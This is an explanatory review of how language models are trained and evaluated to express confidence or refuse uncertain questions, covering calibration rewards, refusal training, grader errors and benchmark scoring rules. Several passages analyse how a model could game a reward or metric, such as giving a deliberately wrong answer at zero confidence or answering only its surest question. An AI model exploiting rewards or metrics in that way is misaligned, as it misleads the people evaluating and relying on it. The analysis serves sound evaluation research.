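In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a program assigns it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misstated confidence. If a model states confidence q, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

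R = a − (q − a)²

The squared term is the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 100%, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, or 0.40 on average. If it states 50%, it earns 0.75 or −0.25, which averages 0.45. If it states 70%, it earns 0.91 or −0.49, which averages 0.49. For any chance p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

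The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, an answer with an honest 70% confidence would average −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. Some other penalties fail even with the correctness term. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an answer with an honest 50% confidence averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still scores 0.

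Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and another with the usual reward for correctness. The training questions came from HotpotQA and require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs, then measured how well the models' stated confidence ranked their answers.

| Training | Right answers, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other datasets |
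|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The evaluation required an answer to every question, so refusals don't affect these figures. The two trained copies are almost equally accurate, but only the second copy's stated confidence is informative. The second copy's prompt also told it to analyse its uncertainty, but that explains little of the difference, because its calibration error was still only 0.09 without the analysis.

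For the copy trained only for correctness, the researchers also computed an external score, the average token probability of the answer. They describe it as performing poorly. It was badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.36, but its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, higher than that of any stated confidence in the table. Its AUROC was lower on the other six datasets (0.60) and on mathematics (0.52), for which the researchers trained separate copies. They didn't compute this score for the copy trained to state its confidence, so the two copies can't be compared on it.

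They did draw several answers per question from that copy and test ways to choose among them. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence selected the right answer more often than counting votes equally or taking the answer with the highest confidence. Agreement among samples therefore still contained information that stated confidence lacked, although this experiment tested how to choose an answer, not how to detect errors in the chosen one. On datasets unlike the training questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also tended to add up to more than 100%, which is visible only when several answers are compared. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds confidence stated during the reasoning.

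### Confidence in each sentence of a long answer

LoVeC extends this kind of training to long answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, a team that shares its first author with the LUQ study, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. With the factuality f and confidence c of each sentence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward for an answer of n sentences is

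r = λ · (1/n) Σ [1 + (fᵢ log cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) log(1 − cᵢ)) / R_max]

where λ and R_max are constants that set the scale. The penalty inside the sum is logarithmic. A true sentence costs 0.11 at a confidence of 0.9, while a false one costs 2.30.

The researchers limited the penalty by keeping c slightly away from 0 and 1, and added a small bonus for factuality. Even so, their published code would give 31.6 points to a certainly false sentence with confidence 0, but only about 27.7 to a sentence with confidence 5 that is equally likely to be true or false. The models didn't exploit this. Llama's answers averaged 134 words and a factuality of 0.72 before training, and 131 words and 0.73 after.

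A second version of LoVeC learns from pairs of answers with identical text but different confidence numbers. In one answer, each sentence's number matches its grade, and in the other the numbers are random and wrong. For these pairs and for the final tests, GPT-4o graded each sentence from 0 to 10 after reading Wikipedia pages or search results. On 312 sentences, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human graders' scores.

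Training used subjects from WildHallucinations, a collection of 7,919 people, places and other things that users had asked chatbots about. The tests used 792 held-out subjects, as well as the 183 people from the biography dataset and long answers about subjects from PopQA. In one setting, the trained model wrote its own text. In the other, it rated fixed text from the original model, so every method scored the same sentences.

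The table gives rank correlations between confidence and factuality for the fixed text. The trained model is the version that learned from pairs. The researchers also averaged its confidence scores with those from LUQ.

| Model and dataset | Stated confidence, untrained | Stated confidence, trained | LUQ | Trained confidence and LUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WildHallucinations | 0.134 | 0.604 | 0.568 | 0.643 |
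| Llama, biographies | 0.108 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.725 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.625 | 0.703 |
| Gemma, WildHallucinations | 0.351 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.561 |
| Gemma, biographies | 0.395 | 0.752 | 0.692 | 0.787 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.626 | 0.712 |

This is the clearest before-and-after evidence on whether a model that expresses doubt still needs an external score. Before training, using LUQ instead of the stated confidence would have raised the correlation by at least 0.43 on every dataset for Llama and by at least 0.15 for Gemma. After training, averaging the two scores raised it by between 0.04 and 0.07. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's accuracy can't explain the drop. LUQ became much less necessary because the stated confidence became informative, though it still helped.

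The combined results have two problems. Zhang and colleagues say they used the fixed text, but for Llama they list the trained model's correlations from the setting in which it wrote its own answers. (The table above uses the fixed-text figures.) They also give the same LUQ results for both settings and don't say that they drew new samples from the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement among samples, apparently from the original model, adds information to trained confidence, but it doesn't test whether disagreement among the trained model's own samples still predicts its errors.

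LoVeC's main reported improvement over LUQ is in calibration. On WildHallucinations, Llama's calibration error was 21.5% with LUQ, 5.0% with the trained model in the table, and 2.5% with the version trained directly on the reward. However, LUQ's scores were not fitted to graded sentences. Fitting a rising curve to some graded examples could have corrected much of LUQ's calibration error without changing its ranking, where LoVeC's lead is only 0.01 to 0.06.

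LoVeC's advantage in speed is larger. It processed the 792 test subjects about 20 times as fast as LUQ because it needs no extra samples. LoVeC has to be trained, but only once, and the whole project used about 1,500 hours of GPU time.

Individual ratings can still be badly wrong. In a sample answer about stiff person syndrome, the model gave a 2 to the false claim that antibiotics are the common treatment. But in an answer about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on expert evidence, it gave an 8 to the false claim that the ruling made a panel of scientific advisers responsible for evaluating such evidence.

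The paper doesn't report refusals, and its results cover every sentence the models wrote. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, LoVeC raised the AUROC of Llama's stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 of sampling consistency. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) used a similar logarithmic reward and reached 0.86 in the same comparison, after training on TriviaQA itself with about 30 times as many examples. Stated confidence can evidently rank answers better than sampling consistency does, given enough training on the right kind of question.

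### Controlling refusals from outside the model

An external score can also replace training to refuse. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train a model only to answer correctly, then withhold any answer whose external confidence score is below a threshold. They call this TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They compared it with methods including TruthRL, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in its standard form, 0 for a refusal.

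For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold so that the model answered the same share of questions as TruthRL. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The confidence scores included semantic entropy and the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on graded answers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

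| Method | Average error rate among attempted answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| Original model, probe | 31.5% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Accuracy-trained model, probe | 26.0% |

TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model with a threshold, but nearly all of that advantage came from giving better answers, not from choosing better which questions to refuse. The researchers show this by splitting the error rate among attempted answers into parts:

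r = r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] · D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate over all questions and c is the share of questions answered. A is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of refused questions that the original model got wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B had a calculated r₀ of 39.8% and a c of 72.7% on TriviaQA. For TruthRL, A was 6.1% and D was 86.2%, so the error rate was 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2%. Semantic entropy left the original model's answers unchanged, so A was 0. D was 86.8%, and the error rate was 22.1%. Over all nine combinations of model and dataset, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL, 84.6% for semantic entropy and 59.5% for token probability.

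This calculation uses the original model's answers in place of forced answers to the questions that TruthRL refused. The trained model might have got more of those questions right, so D probably overstates how many errors the refusals prevented. The averages also depend on how hard the questions are. Qwen2.5-7B got about 80% of the PopQA questions wrong, so even random refusals would have had a D of about 80% on PopQA.

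The accuracy-trained models provide a control that the other studies lack. Their accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points, and they still answered every question. Most external scores ranked the two Qwen models' answers about as well after training as before, but token probability and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Among the 57% of Llama's answers kept using semantic entropy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share that were wrong rose from 32.1% to 34.8% after training, even though the model had become more accurate overall. With a probe refitted to the trained model, the error rate among kept answers fell from 31.5% to 28.3%. Accuracy training alone can therefore weaken an external score, as the LUQ study's result for GPT-4 might suggest, but it doesn't do so in every model.

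Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could find errors among the answers that a Qwen3-8B model trained with TruthRL chose to give. On TriviaQA, the error rates of TruthRL with the probe largely matched those of TAPS with a probe when both answered the same share of questions. On its own, TruthRL answered 78% of the questions and got 15.4% of those wrong. TAPS had an error rate of 5.8% when it answered 60%. If the match holds at 60%, using the probe to withhold another 18 answers per 100 questions would remove about 9 of TruthRL's 12 errors, while withholding 18 at random would remove about 3. An external signal can therefore still be very useful after a model has learned to refuse. The researchers didn't repeat this test with semantic entropy or token probability, which may not contain the information a probe finds in the activations.

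A threshold also gives more precise control than TruthRL over how often a system refuses. With a refusal reward of 0, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above 50%. Raising the refusal reward to 0.5 should move that point to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 should move it to 25%. Yet on TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B answered 77% of the questions when trained with a refusal reward of 0.5, 78% with 0 and 79% with −0.5. An evaluator therefore can't infer from the refusal reward how uncertain a trained model is when it refuses.

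### Models trained to refuse

Training to refuse can have the opposite effect on unfamiliar questions. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about dates, some of which had no answer in the accompanying text. One example was who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she had already divorced. The model earned 1 point for a correct refusal and 2 for an exactly right answer.

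On the easier date questions, the trained model correctly refused more often than a copy that had only imitated sample answers. On the harder ones, it avoided refusing and answered many more unanswerable questions. The researchers then tested the model on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Before training, it had refused 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions and 1,047 answerable ones. After training on the easier date questions, it refused 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. The reward probably contributed to this drop, because it was twice as large for answering as for refusing, and only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable. When the researchers raised that share to half, the model refused every question.

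These counts cover all questions, including those the model refused, but the main experiments don't test an external score. The shift in refusals would change the sample for any such test, because an evaluator who left out refusals would have excluded most of the unanswerable SQuAD questions before training and almost none afterwards.

Even training on a single problem can have a large effect. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on one problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate missing. The training made the model's responses resemble those it gave when prompted to refuse unanswerable questions. After ten updates, it handled 86.1% of unanswerable problems correctly, up from 47.0%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The average entropy of its next-token predictions also fell sharply during training, so a threshold on token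 entropy chosen beforehand could fail afterwards, even if the score still ranked answers equally well. The paper's main comparison grades responses to all the problems and doesn't test whether token entropy predicts the remaining errors.

A model can also express doubt by giving a less precise answer. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, used sampling consistency to create the training examples. They asked a model 20 times for a fact, such as Einstein's date of birth, and found the most precise value that at least 16 answers supported. If the samples disagreed on the day but agreed on 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If they agreed on nothing, it learned to say that it didn't know.

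After this training, all four models in the study gave less precise answers more often on questions where the original model's token probability had been low. This result doesn't show whether a score computed from the trained model would predict its remaining errors. Those errors might be harder to find, since a model that answers "1879" instead of guessing an exact date will give consistent answers more often and be wrong less often, even if it answers every question.

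## Audits of graders, answer length and scoring rules

Computing an AUROC requires knowing which answers are right. People can grade a few hundred answers by hand, but most studies use an automatic grader that compares each answer with a reference answer. Graders make mistakes, and how much these matter depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score being tested.

Santilli and colleagues worked out what happens when they don't. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

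measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 is measured as 0.66. Both uncertainty scores look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks first.

Comparisons between models are less safe, because a few flawed questions can make an external uncertainty score look much weaker on a more accurate model, even if neither model refuses anything. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA questions have a flaw, such as a second acceptable answer. Suppose each flaw makes the grader reject a correct answer, and the score's true AUROC is 0.80 for both models. If a model gets half the questions right, the wrongly rejected answers are few compared with its real errors, and the measured AUROC is 0.79. If a model gets 95% right, it makes only 5 real errors per 100 questions, but the grader marks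 almost 8 answers wrong, and the measured AUROC is 0.69.

### Answer length as a shared cause

Mistakes do more damage when the grader and the uncertainty score both respond to the same feature of an answer. Length is the best-documented example. A score based on the probability of the whole answer treats long answers as uncertain. Graders that count matching words also tend to penalise long answers. One of them, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so its score is

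2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

Many studies require 0.5, which would make this answer wrong. The uncertainty score would then get credit for detecting an error that doesn't exist.

Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each are long. A score that rates long answers as uncertain is useless here, with an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 10 of the 25 long right answers, it accepts 25 short and 15 long answers and rejects 25 short and 35 long ones. The score's AUROC then rises to 0.60. If the grader had instead rejected five short and five long right answers, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

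Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions from four datasets in one brief sentence, then evaluated eight uncertainty methods with seven graders. For comparison, they also used answer length as an uncertainty score. Length performed comparably to the uncertainty methods when the grader measured word overlap or general similarity to the reference, but ranked last when the grader was a judge model. The rankings of answer probability, perplexity (an average over the answer's tokens) and probes also changed greatly with the grader.

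To test the automatic graders, the researchers had four people grade each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The judge models agreed best with the human grades. Results for ROUGE-L F1 and a measure of sentence similarity depended heavily on the cut-off for counting an answer as correct, and with a badly chosen cut-off they agreed with people no better than chance. The graders that agreed best with people also ranked the uncertainty methods more consistently. This supports the explanation based on answer length, although the graded answers all came from one small model. A workshop abstract, *On the Protocol for Evaluating Uncertainty in Generative Question-Answering Tasks*, had already traced conflicting results in earlier papers to the same link between length and word overlap.

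Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style could also affect both a judge model's verdict and the evaluated model's stated confidence. For example, a judge might be more willing to accept an answer that sounds confident. That would make stated confidence look better in a comparison with sampling consistency, but they didn't test this possibility.

### Length as a real signal

Length can also predict errors when the grading is sound, because models trained to reason before answering often write more when a question is difficult for them. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested the number of generated tokens alone as an uncertainty score for Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, with 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The average AUROC was 0.69.

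They then sorted the responses into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table shows how this changed the AUROC for five scores. TokUR makes small random changes to a model's weights and measures the effect on its token probabilities. U-Lens, the researchers' own method, combines average token entropy with signs of uncertainty in the model's activations.

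| Score | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| TokUR | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Across all responses, counting tokens did slightly better than semantic entropy, which requires ten samples. But semantic entropy performed almost as well when the responses were of similar length, so it must contain information that length doesn't. Much of TokUR's apparent advantage came from response length.

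Which column matters depends on the purpose. Someone deciding which answers to check should use length if it helps, since it needs no extra computation. A researcher who wants to know whether repeated sampling is worth the extra computation needs the second column, or preferably a test of both signals together. The second column may slightly understate how well the scores work. If hard questions produce long responses, then responses of similar length come from questions of similar difficulty, and this range restriction leaves every score with less variation to rank.

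### Short refusals in the data

Neither study set out to examine refusals, so any effect of refusals on these results is an inference. Santilli and colleagues gave their human graders two labels and told them to mark an answer "Not Equivalent" to the reference if it lacked essential information. By that rule, "I don't know" is a wrong answer. It is also likely to be one of the shortest, so an uncertainty score that rises with length would rank it among the least uncertain.

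Suppose a model gives 60 right and 40 wrong answers, and length has an AUROC of 0.70. The model also refuses 25 questions with a stock phrase shorter than any of its right answers. If the grader counts these refusals as wrong, the AUROC of length falls to

(40 × 0.70 + 25 × 0) / 65 = 0.43

Now suppose the model reasons at length before each refusal, and the evaluator counts those tokens too. If every refusal is longer than every right answer, the AUROC becomes (40 × 0.70 + 25)/65, or 0.82. The attempted answers are the same in both cases, so an evaluator could conclude that length is misleading or that it is an excellent guide to errors, depending on how much the model writes before it refuses.

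If an evaluator compares only responses of similar length, short refusals would collect in the group with the shortest responses. They would make that group's answers look unreliable even if most of the attempted answers in it were right. The evaluator has to identify the refusals first and report their number and length separately.

People also mislabel refusals. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a necessary detail. For example, a question about the tribe of the chief Geronimo became one about the tribe of "this chief". The models refused or asked for the missing detail on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered the incomplete questions, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions.

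Two raters graded the replies, and their labels matched for 92.5% of the 120 factual replies that both graded. But they marked many requests for clarification as incorrect. Both had graded 19 of these requests and gave all 19 the same wrong label. Graders can agree because they follow the same wrong rule, so high agreement does not show that their labels are correct. The researchers reviewed the replies with the help of an AI model and changed 247 labels to refusals. If those replies had still counted as errors, the error rate on incomplete questions would have been about 68%.

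The correction also affects the results for stated confidence. Among attempted answers, 75.3% of the wrong ones contained no hedge, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. Requests for clarification often begin with a hedge such as "I'm not sure which". If all 247 requests had counted as hedged wrong answers, the AUROC would have been about 0.69, but much of the apparent value of hedging would have come from replies that users could already recognise as refusals.

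The low figure of 0.56 leaves plenty of room for an external score to help. However, the service that ran the models returned no token probabilities, and the researchers didn't run a planned test of repeated answers. They also didn't ask the models to express doubt. Hedging predicted errors better when Tao and colleagues asked for it, although malformed answers explain part of the difference.

### Disagreement between graders

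Judge models are better graders than word overlap, but they disagree with one another. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge can even grade the same answer differently the second time. With graders that measure similarity, results also depend on how similar an answer must be to the reference to count as right. For Llama 2 13B's answers to questions about short passages, changing this cut-off could move one consistency score from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

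Such choices let researchers make a favoured method look good, even unintentionally. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* by choosing the most favourable grader for each method. The table shows how often a method ranked in the top three, first with results averaged over several judge models and then with the most favourable grader.

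| Uncertainty method | Averaged judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

The lowest token probability occasionally ranked in the top three, but it did so half the time when the grader was chosen in its favour. Answer length also did fairly well with averaged judges, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that it came last with judge models. The studies used different models and questions, so length may be a real signal in some short-answer tasks and not in others.

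Ielanskyi and colleagues' first remedy is to use several judges, with different models and prompts. The evaluator computes the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averages the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods meant little. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit.

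Averaging across judges helps only with mistakes that differ between them. If every judge treats "I don't know" as wrong, the average contains the same mistake. Averaging wouldn't have helped Sadi and colleagues, whose two raters mislabelled the same replies.

A second remedy is to use tasks whose answers a program can check. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests and writing tasks with exact constraints on the text. In the writing tasks, a response can meet every constraint yet look nothing like the reference. For these tasks, grades from most judge models ranked the uncertainty methods differently than the exact checks did. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, came close to the same ranking. Exact checks still don't identify refusals, because a reply that declines to write any code fails the tests just as faulty code does.

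Liu and colleagues avoid graders by using multiple-choice questions, for which the dataset already marks the right option. They give the model only the question, then insert each listed option as if the model had written it and compute the confidence in that option. On a question about how climate is generally described, "local weather conditions" should get more confidence than "sand". The model has no chance to refuse, so the method can test a score on questions that the model would normally decline. However, the options may be unlike anything the model would write, and a score that detects that "sand" is wrong might miss the model's own, more plausible errors.

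Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested whether scores rise when a question has no answer or when the words in its accompanying text are shuffled. These tests need no grader, but they could give misleading results for a model that refuses questions. If the model gives ten matching refusals to an unanswerable question, their semantic entropy is zero, so the test would count the uncertainty score as failing even though the model handled the question well.

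To combine results from many tests, they borrow the Elo system that rates chess players. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two uncertainty methods, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. The expected chance that method A, with rating R_A, beats method B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

An Elo lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 200 points to a 76% chance of winning. Elo can compare methods tested on sets of tasks that only partly overlap. But a win by 0.001 AUROC counts as much as a win by 0.1, and any problem in the AUROCs, including how they treat refusals, also affects the ratings.

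The ratings differed between question answering, programming and constrained writing, and no method was best on every task. Simple methods often matched complex ones, especially outside question answering. A ranking of uncertainty scores on short factual questions is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on other tasks.

### Scoring rules for models that refuse

Giving refusals their own label solves the grading problem but raises another, because someone has to decide how a refusal compares with an error. Let c be the share of questions that a model gets right, w the share it gets wrong and r the share it refuses, so that c + w + r = 1. Wei and colleagues discuss several ways to summarise these shares. Correct given attempted is c/(1 − r). The F-score is the harmonic mean of that number and c:

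F = 2 · c · [c/(1 − r)] / [c + c/(1 − r)] = 2c/(2 − r)

The third possibility is to subtract a penalty of k points for each wrong answer, which gives an average score of c − kw.

Each rule rewards a different policy. Suppose a model has answered A of N questions and got C right, and is considering one more answer that has a chance p of being right. Its F-score is now 2C/(N + A). Answering would change it to an expected 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1), which is higher if

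p > C/(N + A) = F/2

A model with an F-score of 0.40 can raise its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 20% confident. This threshold can never exceed 50%, so giving an answer that is more likely right than wrong raises the expected F-score, however harmful errors might be to users.

With a penalty, the threshold is the same for every question. Let the penalty be k = t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence chosen by the evaluator. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of

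p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Refusing scores 0, so answering pays if this is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, and the two pt terms cancel, leaving

p > t

If t is 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. If t is 90%, it costs 9.

| Rule | Formula | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c | 0 |
| Correct given attempted | c/(1 − r) | the model's current score |
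| F-score | 2c/(2 − r) | half the model's current score |
| Penalty of t/(1 − t) | c − wt/(1 − t) | t |

Correct given attempted is easy to exploit because a model could score 100% by answering only the question it is surest of. Pan and colleagues developed the Refusal Index partly because scores under all of these rules change when a model simply becomes more or less willing to answer.

The choice of scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. The next table uses the SimpleQA counts that Wei and colleagues published for two models in 2024.

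| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 38.2% | 28.9% |
| Wrong | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Refused | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| Correct given attempted | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| F-score | 38.4% | 35.0% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −22.6 | −7.2 |

(The paper gives 38.0% for GPT-4o's correct given attempted, which doesn't match its counts.) GPT-4o scores higher than Claude on accuracy and F-score, but lower on correct given attempted and the penalised score. The two models' penalised scores would be equal if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.38 points, which corresponds to a t of 27%. Claude did better for anyone who wants at least 30% confidence before receiving an answer. With a penalty of 1, all eight models in the 2024 table scored below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

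### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most benchmarks report only accuracy, so a refusal scores the same as an error. The paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and software repair (SWE-bench). Nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale that could give a refusal partial credit, but under its instructions an answer with some false claims might score higher.

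The paper proves that refusing is never the best choice when a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, because an answer with any chance of being right has a positive expected score, while a refusal always scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues likewise argue in a 2026 *Nature* article that tests of accuracy give developers a reason to build models that guess.

OpenAI's SimpleQA figures provide the clearest illustration. On accuracy, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24% to 22%, despite an error rate of 75% against 26%. The lead depends on errors being almost free. The models tie if

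24 − 75k = 22 − 26k

which gives k = 0.04. If a wrong answer costs more than about a twenty-fifth of what a right answer earns, gpt-5-thinking-mini is ahead. With a penalty of 1 its score is −4 per 100 questions, against −51 for o4-mini.

A table that lists only accuracy on SimpleQA would make Claude Sonnet 4, which refused most of the questions, look like one of the weakest models. It would also hide the refusals, which already serve as warnings. This affects any claim that less accurate models have a greater need for an external score.

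OpenAI proposes stating the confidence threshold in each question and grading accordingly. A prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score whenever confidence exceeded 67%.) One model can be best at every stated threshold by adjusting how often it refuses, whereas with a hidden threshold, the best model may be one that refuses often or one that rarely does, depending on the penalty. OpenAI wants established benchmarks to adopt such rules because it expects a few separate tests of hallucination to have little influence beside hundreds of tests of accuracy.

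Kumaran and colleagues found that models don't always follow a stated threshold. OpenAI's paper suggests checking a model's accuracy and error rate at several thresholds, which would reveal such failures.

A scoring rule that penalises wrong answers could also measure what an external score adds to a model's refusals. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 22 right and 26 wrong answers, so at a penalty of 1 it scores 22 − 26 = −4. Suppose an external score is used to withhold 10 of those 48 answers, 8 of them wrong. The system then has 20 right and 18 wrong answers and scores +2, a rise of 6 points. Withholding 10 answers at random would raise the score by about 1 point, so the external score adds about 5. Unlike a penalised correlation, this calculation does not credit the external score with refusals the model had already made.

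### Results for current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that tests AI models, separates errors from refusals on questions about fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the penalised rule with a t of 50%. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

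hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + refused)

The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, not the share of all answers that are wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67), so it got about 12% of the questions wrong and refused or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions it didn't answer correctly, is then about 12/21, or 57%, even though roughly seven in eight of its attempted answers were right. A model that answers most questions correctly can have a high hallucination rate while making few errors overall.

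Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate on an earlier version of the benchmark, at 1%. Small models can achieve such rates by refusing nearly every question they can't answer correctly, which may be most of the test. This is further evidence that a weak model can still warn its users often.

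Gemini 4 Argon's net score can't be above 64, the third-highest among the published leaders. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Argon got at most about 65% of the questions right and refused or partly answered about a third or more. Fable 5.2 therefore gets more questions right, because it can answer more of them or refuses less often, while Argon makes far fewer errors. At a penalty of 9, the value for users who want 90% confidence, Fable would score about −29. Argon would rank above it if it got even 15% of the questions right.

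Real rankings also depend on the scoring rule. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, and even the best net scores were only slightly above zero. On a later leaderboard, from before version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 67%, while GPT-6 Astra, with an accuracy of at most 65%, led on net score by 44 to 43. Scores have risen a great deal since the launch, even though version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy.

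As models improve and refuse more questions, external scores become harder to test on the remaining answers. Argon answered at most about 4% of the questions wrongly, so an evaluator would need at least about 2,500 questions to collect 100 errors. A test with a few hundred questions, the size of many studies of biographies, might contain only a handful of errors. A few grading mistakes, or a few refusals counted as wrong answers, could then greatly change a score's AUROC.
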